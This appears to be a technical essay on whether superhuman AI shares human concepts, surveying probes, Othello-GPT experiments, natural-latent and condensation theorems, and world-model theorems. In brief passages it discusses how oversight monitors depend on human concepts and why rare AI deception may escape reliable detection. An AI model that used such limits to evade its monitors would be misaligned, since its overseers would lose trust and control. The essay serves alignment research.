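# Whether superhuman AI will share human concepts: what theorems and experiments can show

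## The question and the two kinds of evidence

Temperature summarizes the motion of an enormous number of molecules in a single number. A cook and a physicist can both use it without knowing where any one molecule is. An AI system far more capable than any human might track matter in much finer detail than a thermometer does, and nobody knows whether anything inside it would still correspond to temperature, to "dog", or to "this person is unharmed". Concept universality is the claim that different learners, including humans, arrive at largely the same concepts. The question is whether this holds for learners far more capable than humans.

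Without theorems or experiments, it's easy to argue this either way. The concept of temperature compresses so much information so well that a capable system would seem to be worse off without it. On the other hand, people have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since the ancient Greeks, and a system that does physics better than people do will presumably go on replacing them. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that everyday concepts will probably survive in advanced AI while theoretical ones probably won't, since the Greeks' concept of a dog has lasted much better than their physics. That's a reasonable guess, but it doesn't settle the case of temperature, which is both an everyday concept and a theoretical one.

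### Terms, and what hangs on the answer

A concept, here, is a variable that a mind or model tracks in order to predict or act. An ontology is the whole set of concepts with which an agent describes the world. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model posits to explain what it observes. Temperature qualifies: nobody sees it, and people infer it from a column of mercury or a burnt finger. (One special class, the natural latents, has properties strong enough to support theorems about translation between minds.)

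This is harder with neural networks, because no programmer writes down their concepts. A network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers at each layer, and these numbers are its representation of the input. To look for a human concept in them, researchers usually train a linear probe. They collect many inputs, label each one by hand ("hot", "cold"), and fit a linear model that predicts the label from the network's internal numbers. If the probe does well on new inputs, a weighted sum of those numbers contains information about the label.

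"Superhuman" also covers two kinds of system. A narrow superhuman system outperforms the best humans in one domain, as chess programs do. A general one outperforms them in nearly all domains, which is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom means by superintelligence. Researchers can examine the inner workings of narrow systems today, but they have no general system to examine.

Three practical jobs depend on how much sharing there is. Oversight means watching a system for trouble, and as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability*, monitors necessarily rely on categories that humans can specify, such as deception or harmful intent. Ontology identification means finding which part of a system's ontology, if any, corresponds to a given human concept, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. Value specification means giving a system goals,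 and a goal like "keep people unharmed" has to attach to some variable in the system's own model of the world. (A warning for anyone who reads further: *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses "ontology identification" for a different job, that of getting an agent to have an ontology its designers chose.)

### Three versions of the universality claim

The most detailed version comes from interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined image-recognition networks neuron by neuron. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's numbers, often a single neuron, that typically responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Their universality hypothesis is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features plus the connections between them.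 They had found curve detectors in four different architectures, but they called the claim speculative and the evidence anecdotal. A later paper, *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, reports that for pairs of large vision models, a few hundred shared features are typically enough to achieve 89 to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts from the physical world instead of from networks. His post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims: most physical systems affect distant things only through a small summary of themselves, those summaries are the concepts humans ordinarily use, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. In a box of bouncing balls, for example, tiny uncertainties about positions grow so fast that soon only conserved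 quantities, such as the total energy, help anyone predict anything, however clever the predictor. Wentworth allows that a mind may lack some natural abstractions, as people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But he claims that the abstractions are roughly discrete, so two minds that both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it. Commenters on the post objected that human cultures, and even schools within one science, use different concepts despite people having near-identical brains. This is a decent objection to the idea that there is only one natural set of concepts, but a weaker one to the idea that minds draw their concepts from a limited range.

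*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, different data and even different kinds of input (pictures, text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which here stand for training data. The evidence is that similarity scores rise as models get more competent. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much this shows. It argues that the claimed convergence is a much stronger kind of agreement than the overlap between neighbouring data points that the original evidence measures, and that global convergence remains an open question.

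Only Wentworth's version includes humans in its statement. The other two concern what networks share with each other. Both papers point to some resemblance between networks and brains, but the claim that models agree with us needs separate support beyond evidence that they agree with each other. Pierucci and colleagues note that two independently trained systems could converge on the same internal distinction even if it has no adequate human description.

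### What a theorem carries, and what a trend carries

A theorem on this subject has the form "any agent that satisfies A has property B". An agent's capability matters only if A requires it, so the theorem applies to exactly those superhuman systems that satisfy A.

Here is a toy one. A cylinder holds N molecules of an ideal gas at some steady temperature, and an experimenter can set its volume V to anything with a piston. An agent predicts the pressure P. Let A be: the agent knows V, and its predictions are always right. The gas law is PV = NkT, with k a physical constant, so anyone who knows N can take a single prediction and calculate

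T = PV / (Nk).

It follows that the temperature can be computed from the agent's predictions (B). The proof is the same for a schoolchild and a superintelligence. Small errors in the predictions cause only small errors in the temperature; for example, predictions that are 1% off give a temperature that is 1% off.

A theorem like this can disappoint in two ways. First, A may be false. Real gases aren't ideal, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent with no reason to predict pressures. Second, B may be weaker than one hoped. The proof doesn't show that the agent has an internal temperature variable. The agent might track molecules one at a time and compute an average only when someone asks about the pressure. Huh and colleagues' paper has a real example of A failing. Alongside its measurements, it includes a proof that certain learners end up with the same measure of similarity between events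 whatever kind of observation they learn from, pictures or words. The proof requires each observation to correspond one-to-one with an event in the world. As the paper acknowledges, a photograph of an eclipse and a sentence about the eclipse don't meet that condition.

An experiment, unlike a theorem, provides a trend across existing systems. That trend will extend to future systems only if whatever caused it still operates in them, and the trend alone doesn't show whether it will.

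Consider a toy example with 100 questions of the form "which of these two objects is hotter?", ordered from easiest to hardest. Humans get the first 95 right and the last 5 wrong. Suppose models master the questions in the same order, so that a model of skill k gets only the k easiest right. Because each question has only two possible answers, a model and a human who are both wrong give the same answer. Agreement with humans then rises until skill 95 and falls after that. Models agree with humans on 75 questions at skill 70, 85 at skill 80, 95 at skill 90 and all 100 at skill 95. At skill 98 they agree on 97, and a perfect model agrees on only 95. Someone who plotted only the results for skills 70, 80 and 90 would see a straight line and could conclude that better models are more human-like. The models get closer to the truth throughout, and agreement rises at first because humans already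 answer correctly the questions that the models are learning.

Real trends have messier causes, and some of them look fragile. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to build systems that mimic human reasoning, which by itself would push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Shared architecture may also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random, untrained weights scored as more alike (0.864 on a common similarity measure) than trained ones (0.612). On that measure, at least, a good part of the resemblance between models comes from their common architecture rather than from what they learned about the world, and a future system with a different architecture would lose that part.

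Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and allow that a special-purpose system may find shortcuts detached from reality. So a narrow superhuman system with strange concepts wouldn't refute their argument, and finding familiar concepts in one would be little evidence about general systems. There are no data on general superhuman systems, as the introductory site AISafety.info notes. Predictions about them would have to come from theory, and the site judges the theory of natural abstractions far from developed enough to provide them.

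### Four tests for a shared concept

"The model has the concept of temperature" can mean several things, and a good deal of disagreement comes from people meaning different ones. The field has no agreed yardstick, so the one here is home-made. It asks four things about a human concept and a system:

- **Recoverable**: the concept is some function, however complicated, of the system's internal state.
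- **Readable**: a simple map, such as a linear probe, extracts it from that state.
- **Used**: changing the internal variable for the concept changes the system's behaviour as the concept predicts.
- **Robust**: the system's concept and the human one still agree on unusual inputs, and on inputs that someone has found by optimisation.

The gap between the first two is wider than it looks. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate it with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains all the information in the original, and a reader with unlimited computing power could get it out. To a realistic reader it's worth about nothing. They define the information that X gives about Y to a reader who is limited to a set 𝒱 of prediction rules as

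I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

Let X be a network's internal state, Y a human label, and 𝒱 a set of rules for predicting Y. H_𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in 𝒱 achieves when given X, where surprise is the negative log of the probability assigned to the right answer. H_𝒱(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without X. The concept is recoverable if X removes all uncertainty about Y when 𝒱 contains every possible rule. It is readable if X still removes almost all of that uncertainty when 𝒱 contains only linear rules.

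One example in a trained network comes from Othello, a board game in which trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal next moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report accuracies for several probes that try to recover the board from the model's internal activations. A non-linear probe that had to classify each square as black, white or empty was right 98.7% of the time at its best layer. A linear probe was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most likely colour. So black and white are almost fully recoverable with a non-linear probe, but they aren't readable with a linear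 one.

Nanda and colleagues then trained the linear probe to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, and its accuracy rose to 99.6%. These labels differ from the earlier ones only in that they depend on whose turn it is, but that difference had been enough to stop a linear probe from recovering the board. A probe may therefore fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

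The first test is easy to pass because the list of moves determines the board, so the board can be recovered from the raw input without any network. Readability is a stricter test, but a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so use must be tested separately. Nanda and colleagues pushed the network's internal numbers along the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to flip one square, then compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. Average errors fell from 2.72 without the push to 0.10 with it. Use is a matter of degree, though. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board appears, so it probably also uses some shortcut.

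All four tests check for a chosen human concept, so they can't detect what else a system contains. A system could pass every test for every human concept and still rely partly on concepts that humans lack. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for internal distinctions with no adequate human counterpart. They argue that researchers could locate one, manipulate it and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents. Whether trained models have any is an open empirical question.

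Robustness is the hardest of the four to establish. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on mostly the same photographs, though only the fur detector should fire on a fur coat. Othello-GPT has passed a mild test of robustness: Li and colleagues removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, and the network's error rate on legal moves was still only 0.02%. This test used unfamiliar inputs, but it measured the network's predictions more directly than the board variable behind them. A much harder test would search deliberately for inputs on which the probe and the real board disagree. A superhuman system that plans towards a goal stated in a human concept would routinely run that kind of search.

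## Theorems on translating one mind's concepts into another's

The natural abstraction hypothesis began as a conjecture about physics. Part of it has now been proved for two agents who predict the same things but may think about them differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of the other agent's latent variables, whatever those are. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the difficulty famous: two models can make the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. So agreement in predictions doesn't guarantee agreement in concepts unless some further condition holds.

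### Two agents and a divided world

The two agents are Alice, a human, and Bob, an AI system, though the mathematics does not depend on one being human and the other an AI. Both are Bayesian, meaning each has a probabilistic model of observable variables and the latent variables that explain them.

Alice and Bob agree on a way to divide some of what they observe into two parts, X1 and X2. These might be two regions of a gas, or one room today and the same room tomorrow. They also assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in the two parts:

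P(X1, X2 | Alice's model) = P(X1, X2 | Bob's model).

This is "agreement on observables". The two may disagree about anything outside X1 and X2, and their latents Λ_A and Λ_B may have nothing obvious in common.

Each latent does have to explain whatever connection exists between the two parts. That is, X1 and X2 are independent once one knows the latent:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

This condition is called mediation, and a latent that meets it is a mediator. For example, if a die may be loaded, its first 500 rolls carry information about the next 500, because an excess of sixes is evidence that more sixes are coming. But someone who already knows the die's exact bias learns nothing about the later rolls from the earlier ones, so the bias is a mediator.

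The other condition is redundancy. A variable Λ is redundant over X1 and X2 if each part alone determines it, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bike's colour in a photograph, which is visible in any small patch of the bike. In practice this holds only approximately. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λ | X1) or H(Λ | X2), which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing that part. A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator and redundant.

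### A mediator determines anything redundant

The first theorem is that if Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

To see why, suppose that given Λ, the bike could still be red or blue. Two patches of the photograph, X1 and X2, each settle the colour, so if you saw red in X1 you would know that X2 is red too. X1 would then provide information about X2 that Λ doesn't, which mediation rules out. So Λ must settle the colour as well.

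The approximate version follows the same path. Let ε_med be the information that X1 and X2 still share once one knows Λ, and let ε_red be the larger of the two redundancy errors. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a separate proof using information theory. A short information-theoretic argument splits the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known into the part that learning X1 would remove and the part it wouldn't. The part it wouldn't remove is at most ε_red, because X1 alone determines Λ′ to within ε_red. The part it would remove is the information that X1 and Λ′ share given Λ. Because X2 also determines Λ′ to within ε_red, this shared information is at most ε_red more than what X1 and X2 share given Λ, which is itself at most ε_med. The two parts add up to the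 bound, ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to recording whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch predicts the first batch's median almost perfectly, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem therefore implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about that median. A direct calculation with the normal approximation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose by a factor of about three.

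Almost all of the doubt comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. If the bias is exactly one half, knowing it doesn't help in guessing the winner.

### Concepts that come with a guarantee

The second theorem identifies the concepts for which Alice can be certain of a translation. If her latent is natural, it's redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. So Bob's latent determines hers, and she doesn't need to know anything about him beyond that assumption.

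The converse also holds. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that covers every Bob who meets the conditions. One such Bob uses X1 itself as his latent, which is allowed because someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more from it about X2. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1. Another Bob uses X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2. Her latent is then redundant as well as a mediator, so natural latents are exactly the latents with guaranteed translation. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other, and the two have the same concept up to relabelling.

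The standard example is temperature in an ideal gas at equilibrium, divided into chunks much larger than a molecule. Temperature satisfies redundancy because any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of it. It satisfies mediation because chaotic motion makes the molecular details of well-separated chunks nearly independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition and don't prove it. The toy theorem about the gas in a cylinder covered only agents who predict pressures correctly, whereas here Bob just needs some latent variable that explains why one region of the gas resembles another. The same reasoning applies when one quantity, such as the energy in the box of bouncing balls, stays constant for a long time while everything else gets scrambled. That quantity is then approximately a natural latent between the early state and the late one.

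Wentworth and Lorell have also studied "stochastic" natural latents, where each part has to provide only as much information about the latent as both parts together, even if that isn't everything. They conjectured that wherever one of these exists, a deterministic natural latent (the kind defined above) of comparable accuracy exists too. After offering a bounty for a proof, they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, by Alfred and Jeremy, recounts how two outside researchers worked through that proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw in one step. A year later, a new proof was added to the announcement post. The two translation theorems don't depend on this conjecture, since they concern only deterministic latents.

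### When Bob predicts better than Alice

The condition that both minds assign the same probabilities to observables fails almost by definition when one is human and the other is superhuman. Humans and a general superhuman system would presumably still give much the same odds that a cup on a table will be there in a minute, but people want to know about the system's concepts mostly in cases where it predicts things they don't.

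Wentworth and Lorell don't treat this case, but their first theorem covers a good part of it, because that theorem involves only one set of probabilities and they can all be Bob's. Let C be a human concept that people can read off either part, as f1(X1) or as f2(X2). Suppose that by Bob's probabilities the two readings nearly always match, so that X2 leaves only ε bits of uncertainty about f1(X1). Suppose also that Bob's latent mediates to within ε_med. Then, with C = f1(X1),

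H(C | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + ε.

There's only one ε, because X1 gives this reading exactly. Alice's probabilities have dropped out completely.

C doesn't have to be a mediator. A dog's ear and a dog's paw each show that the animal is a dog, but knowing that it's a dog doesn't make the ear and the paw independent, since both depend on the breed. "Dog" is therefore not a natural latent over ears and paws. But it is redundant over them, so any mediator Bob uses will determine it.

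The translation now runs in only one direction. Suppose Bob knows that a faint sound wave, which no human has noticed, links two regions of the gas. Under his probabilities, temperature no longer mediates between the regions, so his latent has to contain the wave as well as the temperature. Alice's concept is a function of his, but not vice versa. This allows for many concepts that humans lack.

People can partly check whether a concept stays redundant under better predictions without looking inside Bob. If they've taken both readings in a great many cases, and the readings matched 99% of the time, a well-calibrated Bob will also expect a match about 99% of the time in similar cases. For a yes-or-no concept, a 1% mismatch rate leaves at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty. If the answer is "yes" half the time, the initial uncertainty is one bit, and a perfectly mediating latent removes at least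 92% of it.

Other concepts won't translate. A graphologist claims to read honesty from a person's handwriting, and a phrenologist from the shape of the skull. Bob will expect their readings to match about as often as they would by chance, so the theorem guarantees nothing, which seems right.

Rare events are more worrying. A concept that applies in only 1% of cases has only 0.081 bits of uncertainty, so 99% agreement between the two readings guarantees nothing. To guarantee anything useful, the readings have to disagree far less often than the event occurs. If they disagree once in 10,000 cases, the bound drops to about 0.0015 bits, under 2% of the original uncertainty. Deception by an AI system may well be rare in this sense, and people have no pair of readings for it that is nearly that reliable.

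The agreed division into parts looks like the easiest assumption to meet, because people can pick two sets of sensors and feed Bob the data from both. His probabilities must be those he holds before he looks at a particular case, since once he knows everything about a case, he has no uncertainty left for the theorem to bound.

None of this makes a concept robust, because the entropies are averages over ordinary cases. An average can be small even with complete failure in a few of those cases, as with the nearly fair coins, and a system that searches for unusual situations could end up in them. For example, a camera and a visit to the vault both normally reveal whether the diamond is there, but the camera is no longer reliable if somebody puts a photograph of a diamond in front of it.

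### The Bob who stores everything

The proof of the second theorem relied on a Bob whose latent is X1 itself, and this case is also the main reason not to expect too much from the result. A hard disk with a complete recording of X1 meets every condition the theorem places on Bob's latent. The concept is a function of what's on the disk because it was already a function of X1. Encrypting the recording with a known key wouldn't change this. By the four tests, the theorem shows that a concept is recoverable, but not that a linear probe could read it or that the system's behaviour depends on it.

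Language models come close to this case. A typical one keeps a set of internal numbers for every word it has read, and predicts the next word from all of them. Let X1 be the first half of a document and X2 the second half, as the model would continue it. The first half affects the model's predictions only through the stored numbers, so by the model's own probabilities they mediate exactly between X1 and X2. Either half is enough to identify the document's language, so it follows that the language can be recovered from the stored numbers. But those numbers normally contain enough information to reconstruct the words themselves. The model is in effect a Bob who stores X1, so we learn only that a text's language is a function of the text.

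To get from "recoverable" to something stronger, Bob needs a reason not to hoard. Wentworth and Lorell suggest one. Any mediator determines a natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest mediator there is, and a system with limited bandwidth somewhere between its inputs and its predictions should tend to represent it. They present this as an intuition. In the exact case one can make it precise. Since Bob's latent determines Alice's natural latent,

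H(Λ_B) = H(Λ_A) + H(Λ_B | Λ_A).

If Bob has room for only δ bits more than her concept takes up, the last term is at most δ. With no spare room, he has her concept and nothing else, but only up to relabelling, and the relabelling could be scrambled enough that a linear probe couldn't recover the concept. More capable systems will probably also have more spare room, which weakens the pressure to share her concept in the systems where we would want it.

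Some human concepts have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists if and only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value. Suppose two conversations with a man each leave a good or bad impression of his honesty with equal probability, and the two impressions match 90% of the time. Every combination of impressions can occur, so the only functions that always agree are constants, and the impressions are not independent given a constant. Taking the first impression as the latent gives perfect mediation but a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, when the latent has only one bit of entropy.

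"This person is unharmed" has a similar problem. A picture of someone's left hand doesn't show whether their liver is damaged. It works better if the two parts are the person on Monday and the same person on Tuesday, because injuries last. It still doesn't work perfectly, because someone who is unharmed on Monday can be hurt on Tuesday.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the parts, but some human concepts apply to a whole scene and others to only part of it. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation attempts to handle all of these concepts together. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) describes the main result as an approximate uniqueness theorem. Under certain information-theoretic conditions, two latent variable models are approximately isomorphic, meaning that each translates into the other with little loss.

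*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the setup with an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook carries tags for the questions it helps with. A guest may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched.

In the mathematical version, the questions are "given variables" and the notebooks are latents. The latents tagged with a given variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of the latents fetched, each conditional on the more widely tagged latents that are fetched with it. This score is never less than the joint entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every possible set of questions, the latents form a perfect condensation.

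Here is a small example. A building has three rooms. The heating is on or off for the whole building, and each room has a window that is open or closed, with all four facts independent and equally likely either way. The given variables are the states of the three rooms, where a room's state includes both the heating and its own window. The costs in bits are:

| How the notebooks are organised | Room 1 | Rooms 1 and 2 | All three rooms |
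|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for the heating, one per window | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One complete notebook per room | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A single notebook with everything in it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the first arrangement is perfect. It's also the only one of the three in which the heating has a notebook of its own.

If two condensations of the same variables are both perfect, any latent in one, bundled with all the latents whose tags include its own, determines the matching bundle in the other, and vice versa. Single latents don't have to match. For example, one could replace the notebook "window 1 is open" with one that records whether the window's state matches the heating's (open and on, or closed and off). The clerk always fetches the heating notebook with it, so the amount to read doesn't change and the condensation is still perfect. But the new notebook is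 useless on its own to anyone who wants to know about the window. Similarly, Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" give black and white only in combination with whose turn it is.

Two natural latents over the same variables are a special case, with a single notebook that carries every tag. Condensation adds notebooks that only some variables share and, as Demski notes, notebooks for details specific to one variable. It also excludes a Bob who keeps everything in one record (the third row of the table), because he uses 4 bits to answer a 2-bit question.

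It does this by assuming that Bob isn't a hoarder. The correspondence holds between agents who both condense well, and it isn't clear why a superhuman system would. Demski acknowledges that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule that a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify except by its results. Ordinary training rewards a network for good predictions and doesn't penalize it for consulting more internal variables. The theorem also assumes that both models assign the same probabilities to the same variables. A better predictor violates this assumption, just as it violates agreement on observables.

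Some data cannot be condensed well. One example is two independent coin flips and a third variable that records whether they differ. Any two of these determine the third, but no two share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. Answering all three questions takes 3 bits when 2 would be enough. Demski attributes the general problem to interaction information, a quantity that can be negative, and warns that even approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible.

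In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems, Eisenstat looks for conditions weak enough to hold for interesting data but strong enough to give a correspondence. His main candidate, "almost perfect condensation", limits the number of latents and requires each latent to be recoverable from any large enough sample of the variables it contributes to. If the latents in both models also have clearly different sets of tags, they should match one to one. Without that extra condition, a small set of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other. He sketches arguments for these claims but hasn't yet published full statements and proofs.

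The survey's worked example uses a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice, each die contributes to many observations, and the latents are the dice's biases. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples, but they are hard to find. In a picture of a tree, for instance, the tree's overall shape is one latent and the shape of a branch is another. If the branch is a large part of the tree, one can't recover the overall shape without information about the branch's shape. He expects similar problems in physical systems with structure at every scale.

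Two reasonable models of the same random walk are related few-to-one, meaning each latent in one depends on a few latents in the other. Ordinary concepts overlap about as much as "tree" and "branch" do, so a few-to-one relation is probably the most one should hope for between them. That would still be much better than what natural latents guarantee, because a human concept would depend on a few of Bob's variables instead of his entire internal state.

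### Objections and tests

The most thorough critique of the natural abstractions programme, *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023), predates the present form of both these theories. It separates two claims that are easily confused. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second, called the redundant information hypothesis, is that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions. The first could be true and the second false, in which case a valid theorem about redundancy would not describe the abstractions those systems share. The paper also gives formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results, including the "telephone theorem", which concerns what information survives a long chain of intermediate steps.

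One of their complaints was that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and Wentworth basically agreed. He had assumed from examples in physics that when two parts of the world share an exact constraint, the constraint will be a small summary of them. He now thinks this is arguably false in general. A file and its backup are a simple counterexample. The file's contents are redundant across the two copies and mediate between them perfectly, so they are a natural latent, but they are as large as the file. The translation theorems don't require natural latents to be small, but the claim that distant things affect each other only through small summaries does require it.

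Jenner and colleagues also doubted that this kind of theory is a good way to find out whether universality is true, and they saw the state of the project almost two years after its announcement as a worrying sign. The 2025 theorems are clean and have explicit error bounds, but they only partly answer these criticisms because they are still theory.

In the comments on Demski's review, a reader asked why condensation should give any hope of making AI systems interpretable. Demski answered that it gives some evidence that different minds share data structures, because they provably do under some conditions. The reader then asked how strong that evidence was and complained more broadly about mathematical frameworks for AI alignment. The reader said that these frameworks prove things only under questionable assumptions, that the assumptions narrow the results in ways that are easy to misread,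 and that the mathematics leaves out something as important as the amount of computation required. The complaint seems fair for condensation, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often real systems meet the conditions. It has less force against the claim that a mediator determines anything redundant, which needs only mild assumptions, but we also learn much less from that claim.

Few people have tested the conditions on real networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite human-interpretable structure inside neural networks, and Huh and colleagues' similarity scores, as evidence that concepts converge in practice, but neither measures mediation or redundancy. Some early experiments computed condensation scores for features extracted by various methods from the internal numbers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. On the opening words of children's stories, features that switch on only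 rarely saved more bits than features from a standard statistical method, and both saved more than random directions. The order reversed when the features had to represent a choice among 50 words. These experiments scored each set of features separately, so they didn't test the theorem's prediction that two sets of features that both score well will contain the same concepts.

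## Theorems that capable agents must model their environment

The translation theorems place such weak conditions on Bob that a hard disk can meet them, and their guarantee doesn't get stronger as Bob becomes more capable. Another group of theorems shows that an agent that succeeds at enough tasks must have a model of its environment, however people built or trained it.

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which says roughly that the best regulator of a system can be a fixed function of the system's state. People often summarize it as the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but the theorem is weaker than that because a constant function counts. By that standard, a heater that is always on contains a model of any room that always needs heating. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a more substantive result in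 *General agents contain world models* (2025).

### How choices reveal probabilities

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current state. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

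A goal is a sequence of sub-goals ("go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher") or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, this agent achieves it at least 54% of the time.

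Suppose we want to estimate the probability P that a robot's gripper picks up a cup on a given attempt. We give the robot an either-or goal: press the red button and then pick up the cup at most k times in 50 attempts, or press the blue button and then pick it up more than k times. The robot has to commit with its first action. As k rises from 0, a perfect agent switches from blue to red when k reaches the median number of successes, which is about 50P. If it switches at k = 15, P is about 15/50, or 0.3. Each attempt takes two sub-goals (get into position and grip, then get the right outcome), so 50 attempts plus the button press give the goal a depth of 101.

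An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong moment, but only where the two options are almost equally good. If P = 0.3, "at most 14" has a 45% chance and "more than 14" has a 55% chance. Choosing red would give the robot only 81% of the best possible chance, and with δ = 0.1 it needs at least 90%. So it must choose blue at 14, and by the same reasoning it must choose red at 15.

The general bound on the error of the estimate P̂ is

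|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when P = 0.5. The bound also applies to agents that usually fail, if they can attempt long enough goals. For an agent with δ = 0.9, the bound is the same at depth n = 901.

When P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P. A transition that works 1% of the time has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 50 attempts, so a good agent will choose "at most 0" straight away, just as it would if the transition never happened. Other goals might reveal more if the environment has a second rare event to compare with the first. The bound guarantees an error below a tenth of P only at a depth of about 22,000. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or a non-zero failure rate doesn't have to learn every low-probability transition, so their theorem has the same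 weakness as the translation theorems.

Richens and colleagues also prove that myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state, need no such model. Someone can correctly say which of two doors more often leads outside without knowing whether it does so 90% of the time or 9%. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can put any limits on the probabilities by watching an optimal myopic agent.

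### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The method still worked fairly well. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after 500 steps to 0.034 after 10,000. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating the probabilities directly from 100 tries would give errors of roughly the same size. Most of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the agent's limited experience rather than the method.

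These agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, although the extraction method used only their choices. The experiment is good evidence that one can extract a model from the behaviour of an agent whose performance is uneven, but it doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model acquire an implicit one. The paper relies on its theorem for that claim.

### Randomized agents and hidden states

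The proof assumes that the agent never randomizes. An agent that chooses a button by coin toss always gets at least half the best possible chance of success on these either-or goals, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that randomized agents must still encode the transition probabilities if δ is below one half. The guarantee is weaker, with an error of at most 0.12 instead of 0.075 at depth 101 when δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5. For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

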